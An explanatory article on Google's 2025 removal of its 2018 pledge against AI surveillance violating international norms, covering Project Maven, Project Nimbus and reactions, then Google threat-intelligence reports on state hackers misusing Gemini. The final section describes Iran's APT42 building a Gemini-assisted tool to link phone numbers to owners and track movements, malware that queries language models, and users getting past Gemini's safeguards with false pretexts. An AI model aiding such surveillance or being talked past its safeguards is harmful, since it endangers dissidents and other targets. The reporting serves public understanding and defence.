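# Google's removal of its AI surveillance pledge and its reports on misuse of Gemini

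## The 2018 promise on surveillance and what it covered

Google, the American technology company best known for its search engine, also develops and sells artificial intelligence. Its main AI product is Gemini, a family of models and the assistant that runs on them. Consumers use the assistant, while businesses and governments can buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software. Since June 2018 Google has published its AI Principles, a statement of how it develops and uses AI. The statement included a promise not to pursue technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms (the surveillance pledge). Google deleted the pledge in February 2025.

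Another part of the company, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), tracks hackers and propaganda networks, including groups it judges to be working for states, and reports on how they misuse Gemini. Google therefore deals with surveillance both as a supplier, deciding what to build and for whom, and as an enforcer of rules on its own users. The surveillance pledge applied to its role as a supplier. In each role, it matters whose surveillance Google acts against, under what rule, and how much of this outsiders can check.

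### Project Maven and the post of 7 June 2018

The pledge came out of a dispute over a military contract. In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google later described its part as a limited contract to identify objects in low-resolution footage, intended to save lives. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the footage analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

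More than 4,000 employees signed a letter protesting the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) quotes the letter's core demand, that Google "should not be in the business of war". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens of resignations, while Nolan reports several. About a week before the principles appeared, Google said that it would not renew the contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018), but it did not cancel the work already under way.

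On 7 June 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the AI Principles in a blog post. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, its products and its business decisions. Seven of them were objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy. A separate list set out four kinds of application for which the company would not design or deploy AI:

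- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where the risk was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

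Pichai also said Google would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them. The list excluded certain applications but no customers, so a defence ministry or an intelligence agency could still buy from Google.

In 2018 Google gave only a faint warning that the list might change. Near the top of the post, Pichai expressed a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", but he was describing the company's approach in general and attached no such reservation to the four exclusions. The Chinese version that Google published a day later, Pichai (2018), *Google 的AI*, has none either. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) and *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) both reprint the list without any caveat. Google's *AI Principles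 2023 Progress Update* (2023) adds a sentence to the list: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." A May 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* ends with the same sentence. Google did explicitly warn that the list might change before deleting it, but only years after the employees who had protested against Maven received the promise.

### The surveillance clause, phrase by phrase

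The words "gather or use information" cover both collecting information, as a network of cameras that records faces does, and analyzing it, as software that searches someone else's footage does. The inclusion of analysis matters because it is most of what an AI company has to sell. The drone video analyzed in Maven, for instance, was the military's own.

Data that a company collects for commercial reasons fits the phrase less well. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, pointed out in *Google*, its analysis of the new principles, that police can require a company to hand over data it did not collect for surveillance, and that surveillance laws often oblige companies to cooperate. On a literal reading, Google could comply with every such demand and still keep its promise, because it would have designed no technology "for surveillance".

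Google did not define "surveillance". In ordinary use the word covers everything from a court-approved wiretap on one suspect to the bulk interception of a whole country's phone calls, and the clause did not rule out either as such. *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), a first assessment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, suggested that Google would do better to avoid building AI-assisted surveillance systems altogether. Google's promise was narrower, and its scope depended on the clause's last three words.

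"Internationally accepted norms" can mean what states do or what states have agreed to in law. EFF saw the danger in the first reading: many countries spy on the citizens of almost every other country, so a norm drawn from prevailing practice would forbid very little. On the second reading the phrase has real content. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Human rights bodies commonly assess surveillance under it by three tests:

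- **Legality.** A public law, precise enough for people to foresee its effects, must authorise the surveillance.
- **Necessity.** The surveillance must serve a legitimate aim that less intrusive means would not achieve.
- **Proportionality.** The gain must justify the harm to the people under watch, bystanders included.

EFF asked Google to state clearly that its "norms" included the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, which civil-society groups drew up in 2013. The principles require communications surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and they add safeguards such as approval by an independent judicial authority. A police force would struggle to meet the same two tests if it scanned every face in a crowded square to find one pickpocket, even if a statute allowed the scan. It would have to explain why ordinary police work would not do and why catching a petty thief justifies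 identifying thousands of passers-by.

Pichai's post contains no such statement. It mentions neither the covenant nor the three tests, and it names nobody to judge whether a project breaks the pledge and no penalty if one does. Google came closest to an explanation in its 2020 progress report, which listed the outside sources its reviewers consult: the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's index of corruption. The declaration protects privacy in general terms. The other two grade countries, so a reviewer could use them to decide which governments to be wary of, but not which kinds of surveillance are acceptable.

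Google built an internal process to apply the principles. In December 2018 it described a responsible-innovation team for first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews by then. The company called the principles "intentionally high-level", to allow flexibility, and planned an external advisory group. The three tiers of governance in its 2021 report were all inside the company, with the executives still at the top. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, likens the method to case law, in which each decision can become a precedent for later ones. The comparison is limited, because courts normally publish their judgments and Google published selected examples. EFF had objected on the first day that the public would have to rely on "internal, secret processes".

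### Facial recognition, December 2018

One of the published examples directly concerns surveillance. In December 2018 Google announced that Google Cloud was holding back any general-purpose facial recognition API until it had dealt with "important technology and policy questions". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use a service that another company runs. With a general-purpose one, a police force or a shopping centre could have matched its own photographs against faces in its own video.

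Google said in 2021 that Google Cloud's product reviewers had proposed the restriction and the executive council had affirmed it, even though this meant forgoing potential business. The council advised the team to build narrow products instead. The first was a tool for recognising celebrities in film and television archives, which Google launched on 30 October 2019, according to *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019). The three worked at Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy Google had hired to assess the tool's effect on human rights. BSR warned that customers might repurpose the tool for surveillance. Google responded by selling it only to vetted media companies, defining "celebrity" narrowly, barring customers from adding faces and allowing celebrities to opt out.

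This decision is the best evidence that the principles could require Google to give something up. It is weaker evidence about the surveillance clause, because Google's announcement cited "abuse and harmful outcomes" without mentioning the clause and presented the decision as a postponement. The restriction also applied only to what Google Cloud sold. Google put face recognition into its own Nest Hub Max, a home display, as an optional feature that does its matching on the device. The decision also didn't restrict face detection, which *Our approach to facial recognition* distinguishes from recognition because it establishes only that an image contains a face, not whose face it is. On that page, still online in July 2026, Google also says that face technology should not be used for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

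### Project Nimbus

In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing, including AI tools. Training materials leaked in 2022 covered face detection, object tracking and software said to read emotion from pictures, speech and writing, according to Computer Weekly's *Google workers oppose cloud contract with Israeli government*. Employees and activists feared that Israel would use such tools against Palestinians, and they cited Google's own AI Principles in opposing the deal.

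Google has consistently said that Nimbus is for Israeli ministries that run ordinary workloads on its commercial cloud, and that these ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the contract is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company was keeping Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles. According to a transcript in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), he answered that everything on Google's public cloud is subject to the terms of service and acceptable use policy.

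That answer shifted the question from the AI Principles, which bind Google, to the terms of service and the use policy, which bind the customer. In Nimbus, even those may not apply in their usual form. According to an Israeli government overview of the contract, "adjusted" terms of service are the only ones in force, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogue. Israel's finance ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. When asked about them, a Google spokesperson said that the company had been clear about which policies govern the contract and that "nothing has changed".

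Before they bid on Project Nimbus, Google's managers foresaw that they would have little control over how Israel used the company's cloud services. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) draws on a confidential risk report from early 2021, which warned that Israel could use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google would have "very limited visibility" into what the customer did and no right to restrict which services or information the defence ministry and the security agency moved to the cloud. BSR, the consultancy from the celebrity-recognition case, advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Google had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

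The same files partly support Google's account. They describe the defence and security workloads under Nimbus as unclassified and place classified work under a separate contract. But unclassified work for a domestic security service can still be surveillance, and the pledge did not exempt unclassified work.

Consultants also recommended writing the AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for surveillance or weapons. Israel did not add them, according to Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, another account of internal documents. It accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke the terms of service or the use policy. But an Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters soon after the award that the tender requirements did not allow Google to end service to the government. Perhaps Google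 may suspend one office but not withdraw altogether, though outsiders cannot confirm this because the terms are secret.

Microsoft's case suggests that an explicit term can give a company grounds to act against a customer. Its terms of service barred mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Microsoft's cloud held phone-call data from large-scale surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft investigated and cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some services. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) recounts that episode alongside the most specific allegation that Google broke its surveillance pledge.

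The allegation comes from a former Google employee, who filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in August 2025. According to internal documents in the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google Cloud in July 2024 to help make Gemini better at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the complainant describes as a military contractor. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran tests. The task closely resembled the one that had set off the Maven protest. The complainant ties it to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for the link, the newspaper notes.

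Google denied breaking its principles. It said its staff had given standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful" use. Alongside this, the Post reported what Google charges for a service that follows objects through video: 15 cents a minute once a customer has used up 1,000 free minutes. At that rate, $200 pays for about 22 hours of footage, though the request concerned Gemini, not that service. Google's reported defence was based on the size of the account, and the company did not say whether analysing such footage for an army would have met internationally accepted norms.

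## The February 2025 revision and the reactions to it

On 29 January 2025, Google published its first detailed report on state-backed misuse of Gemini. The four exclusions were still on its website on 30 January, according to an Internet Archive copy that Tiku and De Vynck cite. On 4 February, Google replaced the AI Principles with a new text that has no exclusions, dropping the surveillance pledge.

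Google announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The post first covered an annual progress report and an updated safety framework for advanced models, then presented the principles without mentioning that Google had removed anything. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance and referred reporters to the post. Google left Pichai's 2018 post online in full, under a note that the principles had since changed.

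Tiku and De Vynck report that Hassabis described a stricter commitment in a 2015 interview. He said that the terms on which Google bought DeepMind, which he had co-founded, ruled out any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology.

### The old and new wording

The table compares the 2018 text with Google's *Our AI Principles*, the 2025 version, which mentions neither weapons nor surveillance.

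| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful technologies | Excluded if likely to cause overall harm; where the risk was material, allowed only if benefits substantially outweighed it | Allowed where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks; safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Weapons | Excluded | No mention |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violated internationally accepted norms | No mention |
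| International law and human rights | Excluded technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control", with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | "Appropriate human oversight" and feedback mechanisms |
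| Privacy | Opportunity for notice and consent, privacy safeguards, control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |

Google was already weighing benefits against risks in 2018. Under the first of its seven objectives, it would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. A project also had to avoid the exclusions, which ruled out any surveillance tool that violated international norms, however useful it might be. With the exclusions gone, a large enough benefit could in principle justify such a tool.

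Google does not say in the new principles whose benefits count, or how it weighs a customer's gain against a stranger's loss of privacy. In the progress report published alongside them, Google (2025) describes research into risks and misuse that informs its pre-launch evaluations and its measures to reduce harm. This process can identify a privacy risk, but someone still has to decide what benefit would justify that risk.

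The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, but in weaker terms. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights. It does not rank these aims, although a user's goal may violate someone else's rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference "almost meaningless". Manyika and Hassabis were firmer in their blog post, writing that Google would focus on work that stays "consistent with" the principles of international law and human rights.

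"Due diligence" could be a real addition. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) refers to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, in which the term has a settled meaning: a company finds out how its business affects people's rights, prevents or reduces the harm, and accounts for what it did. But Google's text doesn't cite the Guiding Principles, and the word "appropriate" lets the company decide how much checking is enough.

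### An example: identifying protesters

Suppose a government asks Google for a tool that identifies protesters from video, and the country's own law permits this.

Under the 2018 text, Google's reviewers would have started with the surveillance pledge. The tool would clearly use information for surveillance, so the decision would depend on international norms. If those norms mean human rights law, the domestic statute helps only with legality, one of the three usual tests. The government would still have to show that identifying the crowd was necessary and proportionate. It could hardly do so for a peaceful march, because people have a right to join one and many would stay away if the police were listing names. Google had also promised an opportunity for notice and consent, and people marching under a camera have no real chance to refuse. On this reading, Google would have had to turn the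 government down.

The old text could still have allowed a sale. The government could narrow its request, for instance to finding one suspected arsonist in recorded footage with a judge's approval, which might well meet all three tests. It could also dispute the norm. When the pledge appeared, Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had organised an academics' letter against Project Maven, objected that states contest the norms on mass surveillance, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. Practice does differ. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that Russia has used facial recognition to identify and arrest anti-government protesters. The European Union's AI Act bans live facial recognition in public places, with very narrow exceptions, and sets strict conditions for using it on recordings.

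Under the 2025 text, the reviewers would ask whether the tool's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks. The government would count public order and quicker arrests as benefits. The risks would fall on the protesters, who have no part in the sale. Google could decide that the risks were too great and cite human rights. Or it could accept the government's account and require human oversight, such as having an officer confirm each match. That would protect people from mistaken identification, but not protesters whom the tool identified correctly.

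Manyika and Hassabis mentioned two further checks. Google's terms of use still prohibit illegal use, but the law permits the tool in this case. The company would also consider whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology, as the 2018 principles already did. Google would presumably scrutinize a custom tool for analyzing footage of protesters more than a police force's use of a standard cloud service on the same footage, though the standard service might be no safer for the protesters.

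Google could refuse the request under either text, but only the 2018 text gave opponents a specific sentence to hold the company to. Human Rights Watch pointed out that Google's workers could cite the old principles when they objected to a project, however faithfully the company had followed them. Under the new text, workers would have to challenge a judgment about risks and benefits, probably without seeing the information behind it.

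### The case for the change

Manyika and Hassabis did not mention surveillance in their argument for the revision. They began by saying that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use and countless organisations build on. This implies that a supplier of such a technology cannot foresee every use, so a list of forbidden uses is no longer suitable. They added that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had since published common frameworks for developing AI safely.

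A columnist in TechCentral, a technology news site, rejected the idea that ethical principles must evolve with the market. Google had already acknowledged in 2018 that many technologies have multiple uses, and it listed factors for judging them. AI's wide range of uses is a good reason to add rules for customers, but a weaker reason to drop a limit on what Google itself designs and deploys.

Their next premise was that countries are competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. Human Rights Watch feared a race to the bottom. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a former Google employee, told Tiku and De Vynck that the argument was old. She said Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned for years that China might overtake the United States.

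Google did face real competition. A week earlier the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which had released a free assistant similar to ChatGPT, had stoked fears that the United States was losing its lead in AI. Google's American rivals had also moved into defence. OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril, and Anthropic with the defence contractor Palantir. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that other firms had stepped in while Google stayed out of military AI. If so, Google's abstention had done little to keep AI away from armies. But a competitor's willingness to sell an abusive surveillance tool does not make it acceptable for Google to sell one.

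Manyika and Hassabis then argued that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. EFF replied that people whom a state spies on or kills by mistake get little comfort from its being a democracy. Irani said the United States had routinely violated international law and human rights. A defender of Google's position could answer that democracies can correct abuses through courts, elections and a free press in ways that dictatorships cannot.

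Even so, the premise does not explain why Google had to remove the surveillance pledge. The pledge never prevented Google from selling a democracy surveillance technology that respected international norms. To justify deleting it, Manyika and Hassabis would have needed to argue either that democracies sometimes need surveillance that breaks those norms or that the norms are too unclear to apply. Asaro's observation that states dispute the norms gives some support to the second argument, but the two executives did not make it. Google also did not write their preference for democracies into its new AI Principles, which do not restrict the kind of government it may supply.

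They concluded that companies and governments sharing these values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google had already promised in 2018 to work with governments and the military in many areas, so cooperation alone did not require the revision. *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement by No Tech for Apartheid, a workers' group that campaigns against Project Nimbus, warns that a company dependent on government business may struggle to protect its users' data from that government. The best reply is that cooperation brings influence. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that the government had worked with technology companies to understand how to use AI responsibly. But a company has more influence if it can credibly refuse some requests,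 and publicly ruling out certain uses had made it easier for Google to refuse.

Some critics thought the real reasons for the change were political and commercial. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that it came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and EFF pointed to the money flowing to defence and surveillance contractors. No Tech for Apartheid said Google's head of personnel had told staff that the company was ending diversity programmes to protect government contracts from "risk". The group cited no similar message about the AI Principles, so the commercial motive for changing them remains an inference from timing and incentives.

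### Reactions about weapons

Most of the reaction in February 2025 was about war. On the day of the change, the Alphabet Workers Union issued *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025). In it, the union's president, Google software engineer Parul Koul, objected that the company had consulted neither its employees nor the public. She said that staff had long felt Google should not be in the business of war, but she did not mention surveillance. Employees also filled Memegen, an internal message board, with sarcastic and defiant posts, including a meme about Pichai, according to the trade publication HRKatha. The posts don't show how many of their colleagues shared their anger.

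Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, said that removing the exclusion for harmful technologies erased the work of many people at Google and that the company would now probably deploy technology "that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Common Dreams reported that Sarah Leah Whitson of the human rights group Democracy for the Arab World Now called Google a "corporate war machine".

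Human Rights Watch argued that armies relying on AI may act on incomplete or faulty data, which endangers civilians, and that the technology makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a decision on the battlefield. Anna Bacciarelli, the organisation's senior AI researcher, said in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* that voluntary principles are no substitute for regulation because a company can abandon them on its own. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, also focused on military use. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticises the new wording as imprecise and calls on Google to honour its earlier commitments.

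Supporters of the change also focused on defence. *Andrew Ng backs Google's military pivot* (Greenwood, 2025) reports that Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain and later DeepLearning.AI, said he was "very glad" that Google had changed its stance. DeepLearning.AI's article argues on moral grounds that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens owe support to the people who risk their lives to protect them. It adds that refusing to engage with military AI does not remove the risks, but concedes that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat. Horowitz, more practically, thought it made sense for Google's policy to reflect the growing importance of AI and robotics to the American military.

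These are serious arguments for lifting a ban on weapons work, since a democracy may need weapons for lawful self-defence. They also support some surveillance, because armies need to watch an enemy's movements. They do little to justify identifying peaceful protesters, and neither Ng nor Horowitz is on record as defending that.

### Reactions about surveillance

Critics of dropping the surveillance pledge objected to surveillance at home as well as in war. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) quotes Matt Mahmoudi, the organisation's researcher on AI and human rights, who warned that AI could expand surveillance enormously and infringe the right to privacy. Amnesty's research had found that facial recognition amplifies racially discriminatory policing and threatens the right to protest. Mahmoudi asked Google to promise again not to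 develop or sell systems that could enable serious human rights violations, and asked states to pass binding rules.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cited China's use of facial recognition to monitor and control Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. It accepted that Google wants to stay competitive, but said the company should justify the change and explain its safeguards in detail. EFF was more worried that AI might be used to analyze intercepted communications and social media posts and produce lists of people for armies to target, in which case surveillance would lead directly to killing.

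No Tech for Apartheid saw a danger in the data Google already holds. Millions of people entrust the company with their photographs, health information and search histories, and the group asked how Google would protect immigrants, transgender people and pro-Palestinian protesters if federal agencies had leverage over its business. The concern is serious, but the pledge would have offered limited protection because it did not cover official demands for such data.

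Several critics also overstated what Google had given up. Its old principles had ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but Amnesty referred to a "ban" on surveillance tools, and Human Rights Watch wrote that the principles excluded AI whose primary purpose was surveillance.

On 19 February, US senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai about the change (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They quoted the old wording exactly and asked about weapons and surveillance separately. They asked why Google had removed the limits and whether it was developing or had deployed AI that could be used for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms. If so, they wanted a detailed description of each project and of how Google would reduce the risks. They also asked how Google would carry out the promised oversight and due diligence,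 and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

The senators' question about surveillance, like the pledge, did not define the norms it referred to, so Google could have answered no by relying on its own undisclosed interpretation. The public would have learned more from a description of Google's surveillance-related projects, whether or not Google thought they broke any norm. The senators set a deadline of 7 March 2025, and neither they nor Google appear to have made any reply public.

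## Google's reports on state-backed misuse of Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Google has published far more about what hostile users do with its products than about the surveillance technology it was building itself, which the senators had asked about. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) issued six reports on the misuse of AI by hackers and propaganda networks. Most of the cases concern break-ins and malicious software, but a few involve states researching or tracking particular people.

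### How GTIG compiled the first report

GTIG based Google's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, on groups it was already tracking. It matched the technical signals it uses to follow these groups and their infrastructure with activity on Google's own platforms. It then studied the prompts the groups had entered into Gemini, using both human analysts and a language model. The review covered only the Gemini web application, not the access that businesses and governments buy through Google Cloud.

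GTIG looked at government-backed hackers, which it calls advanced persistent threats (APTs), and at networks that run information operations (IO), which are coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence people online. It found APT groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, but gave figures for only four countries.

| Country | APT groups using Gemini | IO groups using Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 20 | 3 |
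| Iran | More than 10 | 8 |
| North Korea | 9 | No figure |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

The number of groups is a poor measure of how much they used Gemini. Iranian groups were the heaviest users in both categories and accounted for three quarters of all IO prompts. More than 30% of the Iranian hackers' use came from APT42, a group that specialises in phishing (using deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software). Google did not publish the number of prompts behind either figure, so the Iranian IO prompts could number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

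GTIG concluded that AI was useful to these groups but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". They researched, translated and fixed faulty code faster, but GTIG saw no sign that they had developed novel capabilities. GTIG compared the Chinese hackers' use of Gemini to that of an IT administrator trying to save time. According to Google, Gemini helped with common tasks, while more elaborate or openly malicious requests triggered its safety responses.

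This evidence is limited because Google's Threat Intelligence Group could judge only what known groups did with Gemini, and a careful group might avoid it. Google said Russian hackers may have used Gemini so little because they were avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, or running models on their own machines.

### From productivity gains to autonomous attacks

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI just for productivity and were deploying malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs. Part of this change came from GTIG widening its evidence from Gemini prompts to "the broader threat landscape". The report's leading example from a live operation, a program that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine, queried Qwen, a Chinese model. The program that called Gemini was still experimental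 and could not yet compromise a victim's device. Where state groups had used Gemini directly, Google repeated its January finding of productivity gains.

Sandra Joyce, the Google vice-president responsible for threat intelligence, was more cautious than her team's report. She wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such software.

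The next edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, called language models "essential tools" for state groups, though GTIG had still seen no "breakthrough capabilities". GTIG could now connect some prompts to later attacks. One group, which GTIG had not attributed to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

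By the spring GTIG was describing use on an "industrial scale". Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. It also reported the first case in which GTIG believed someone had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. However, criminals were behind that code, and GTIG did not think they had used Gemini.

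The autumn reports are about agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry out its steps with little human help. The main case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", was a criminal operation that planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. At least one state group was less advanced. According to CyberInsider, a China-linked espionage group tried to build an agent that would explore a target's network, but got no further. GTIG had also not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, nevertheless thought it safe to assume that every threat actor now used AI in some way and had benefited from it.

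GTIG published its sixth report, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", on 16 November 2026. The report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes attackers as increasingly moving past basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. Google's companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), presents the company's own Gemini-based defence against such attacks. Google sells this defence, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. In GTIG's favour, it played down the danger in January 2025, when alarm would have served the same interest.

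### The cases that concern surveillance

GTIG's test of whether AI gives attackers a novel capability suits hacking better than surveillance. A state that wants to watch a critic may need only a search, a translation and a way to sort its records. Gemini does these tasks for ordinary users every day, and a productivity gain for the state can have serious consequences for the critic.

In its January 2025 report, GTIG listed "individual dissidents" among the subjects that Iranian government-backed groups had researched with Gemini, alongside defence organisations, foreign governments and social issues in Iran. Google did not say how many dissidents there were, whether they lived in Iran or abroad, or what Gemini had told the groups about them. The Iranian groups also researched ways to extract text messages, contacts and social media accounts from Android phones. These methods could be used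 for surveillance or ordinary theft, and Google did not say whose phones the groups had in mind.

APT42 went further. In November 2025, Google reported that the group had used Gemini to develop and test what GTIG called a "Data Processing Agent". The tool was meant to turn questions in everyday language into database queries, so that an operator without technical training could search sensitive personal data. APT42 described the structure of several kinds of records to Gemini and worked on three sorts of query:

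- linking a phone number to its owner;
- tracking a person's travel patterns;
- listing people who share certain attributes.

Together these queries would let an operator start with an unknown number, identify the caller, follow that person's movements and look for others like them. This is the closest match in the reports to the kind of technology the surveillance pledge described. The last query is the most worrying for a population as a whole because it can produce suspects nobody had named before.

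Google called the tool an attempt and did not say whether it worked, where the personal data came from, or whether APT42 had real records or only knew their layout. The case therefore shows what the group wanted to build, but gives no evidence that anyone used the tool to track people. Google still classed the activity with the productivity gains it had reported in January 2025. That may be right when the tool is compared with existing hacking tools, since companies commonly query databases this way.

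In February 2026 Google reported similar research by Temp.HEX, a group based in China. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed profiles of particular people, including targets in Pakistan. It also collected data on the operations and structure of separatist organisations in various countries. GTIG saw no direct targeting resulting from this research, but Temp.HEX included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign soon afterwards. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the research and the campaign were connected.

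Separatist organisations can include armed groups that any government would investigate and peaceful movements whose members are protected by human rights law. Google did not say which organisations these were. It could act without settling this because it was enforcing rules against a hacking group, but under the old pledge the same distinction could have decided whether Google was allowed to build a tool.

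A Russian case from September 2026 comes closer to routine monitoring. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that UNC5792, a Russia-based group, experimented with AI models in bots that analysed Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. AI suits this work because it can sift more messages than a team of officers could read. Mitchell does not report whose channels the group analysed or whether Gemini was among the models.

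Two cases from May 2026 could be classed as either surveillance or hacking. In one, an attacker tried to learn the exact model of computer that a high-value target used and asked a language model for photographs of the target using that computer. GTIG treated this as preparation for a break-in. The other is PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET. It sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and used the answers to operate the phone. It could also capture the owner's PIN or lock pattern. Such software can be used to spy on its victim, but GTIG did not attribute it to any state.

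Much of the other research on people that the reports describe is harder to class as surveillance. For example, Chinese propaganda networks used Gemini to study Taiwanese politicians and their actions towards China, as a journalist or diplomat might. APT42 profiled an individual when it gave Gemini a target's biography to invent a persona the target would trust, but its immediate purpose was phishing.

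### How Google says it enforces its rules

Enforcement begins with the tracking that GTIG used for its first report. Once GTIG ties an account to a known group, it can review the group's requests. Gemini may already have refused some of them by then, but Google acknowledged in November 2025 that users had sometimes got past the safeguards by giving false pretexts.

Google then disables the group's accounts and projects, as it reported doing in the APT42 and Temp.HEX cases. Google DeepMind uses what GTIG has learned to strengthen the model and its classifiers, which flag suspect requests or answers. Google says it also works with law enforcement "when appropriate", but does not explain when that is. It did not mention a referral to the police or a warning to the people the group had researched in either the APT42 or the Temp.HEX case.

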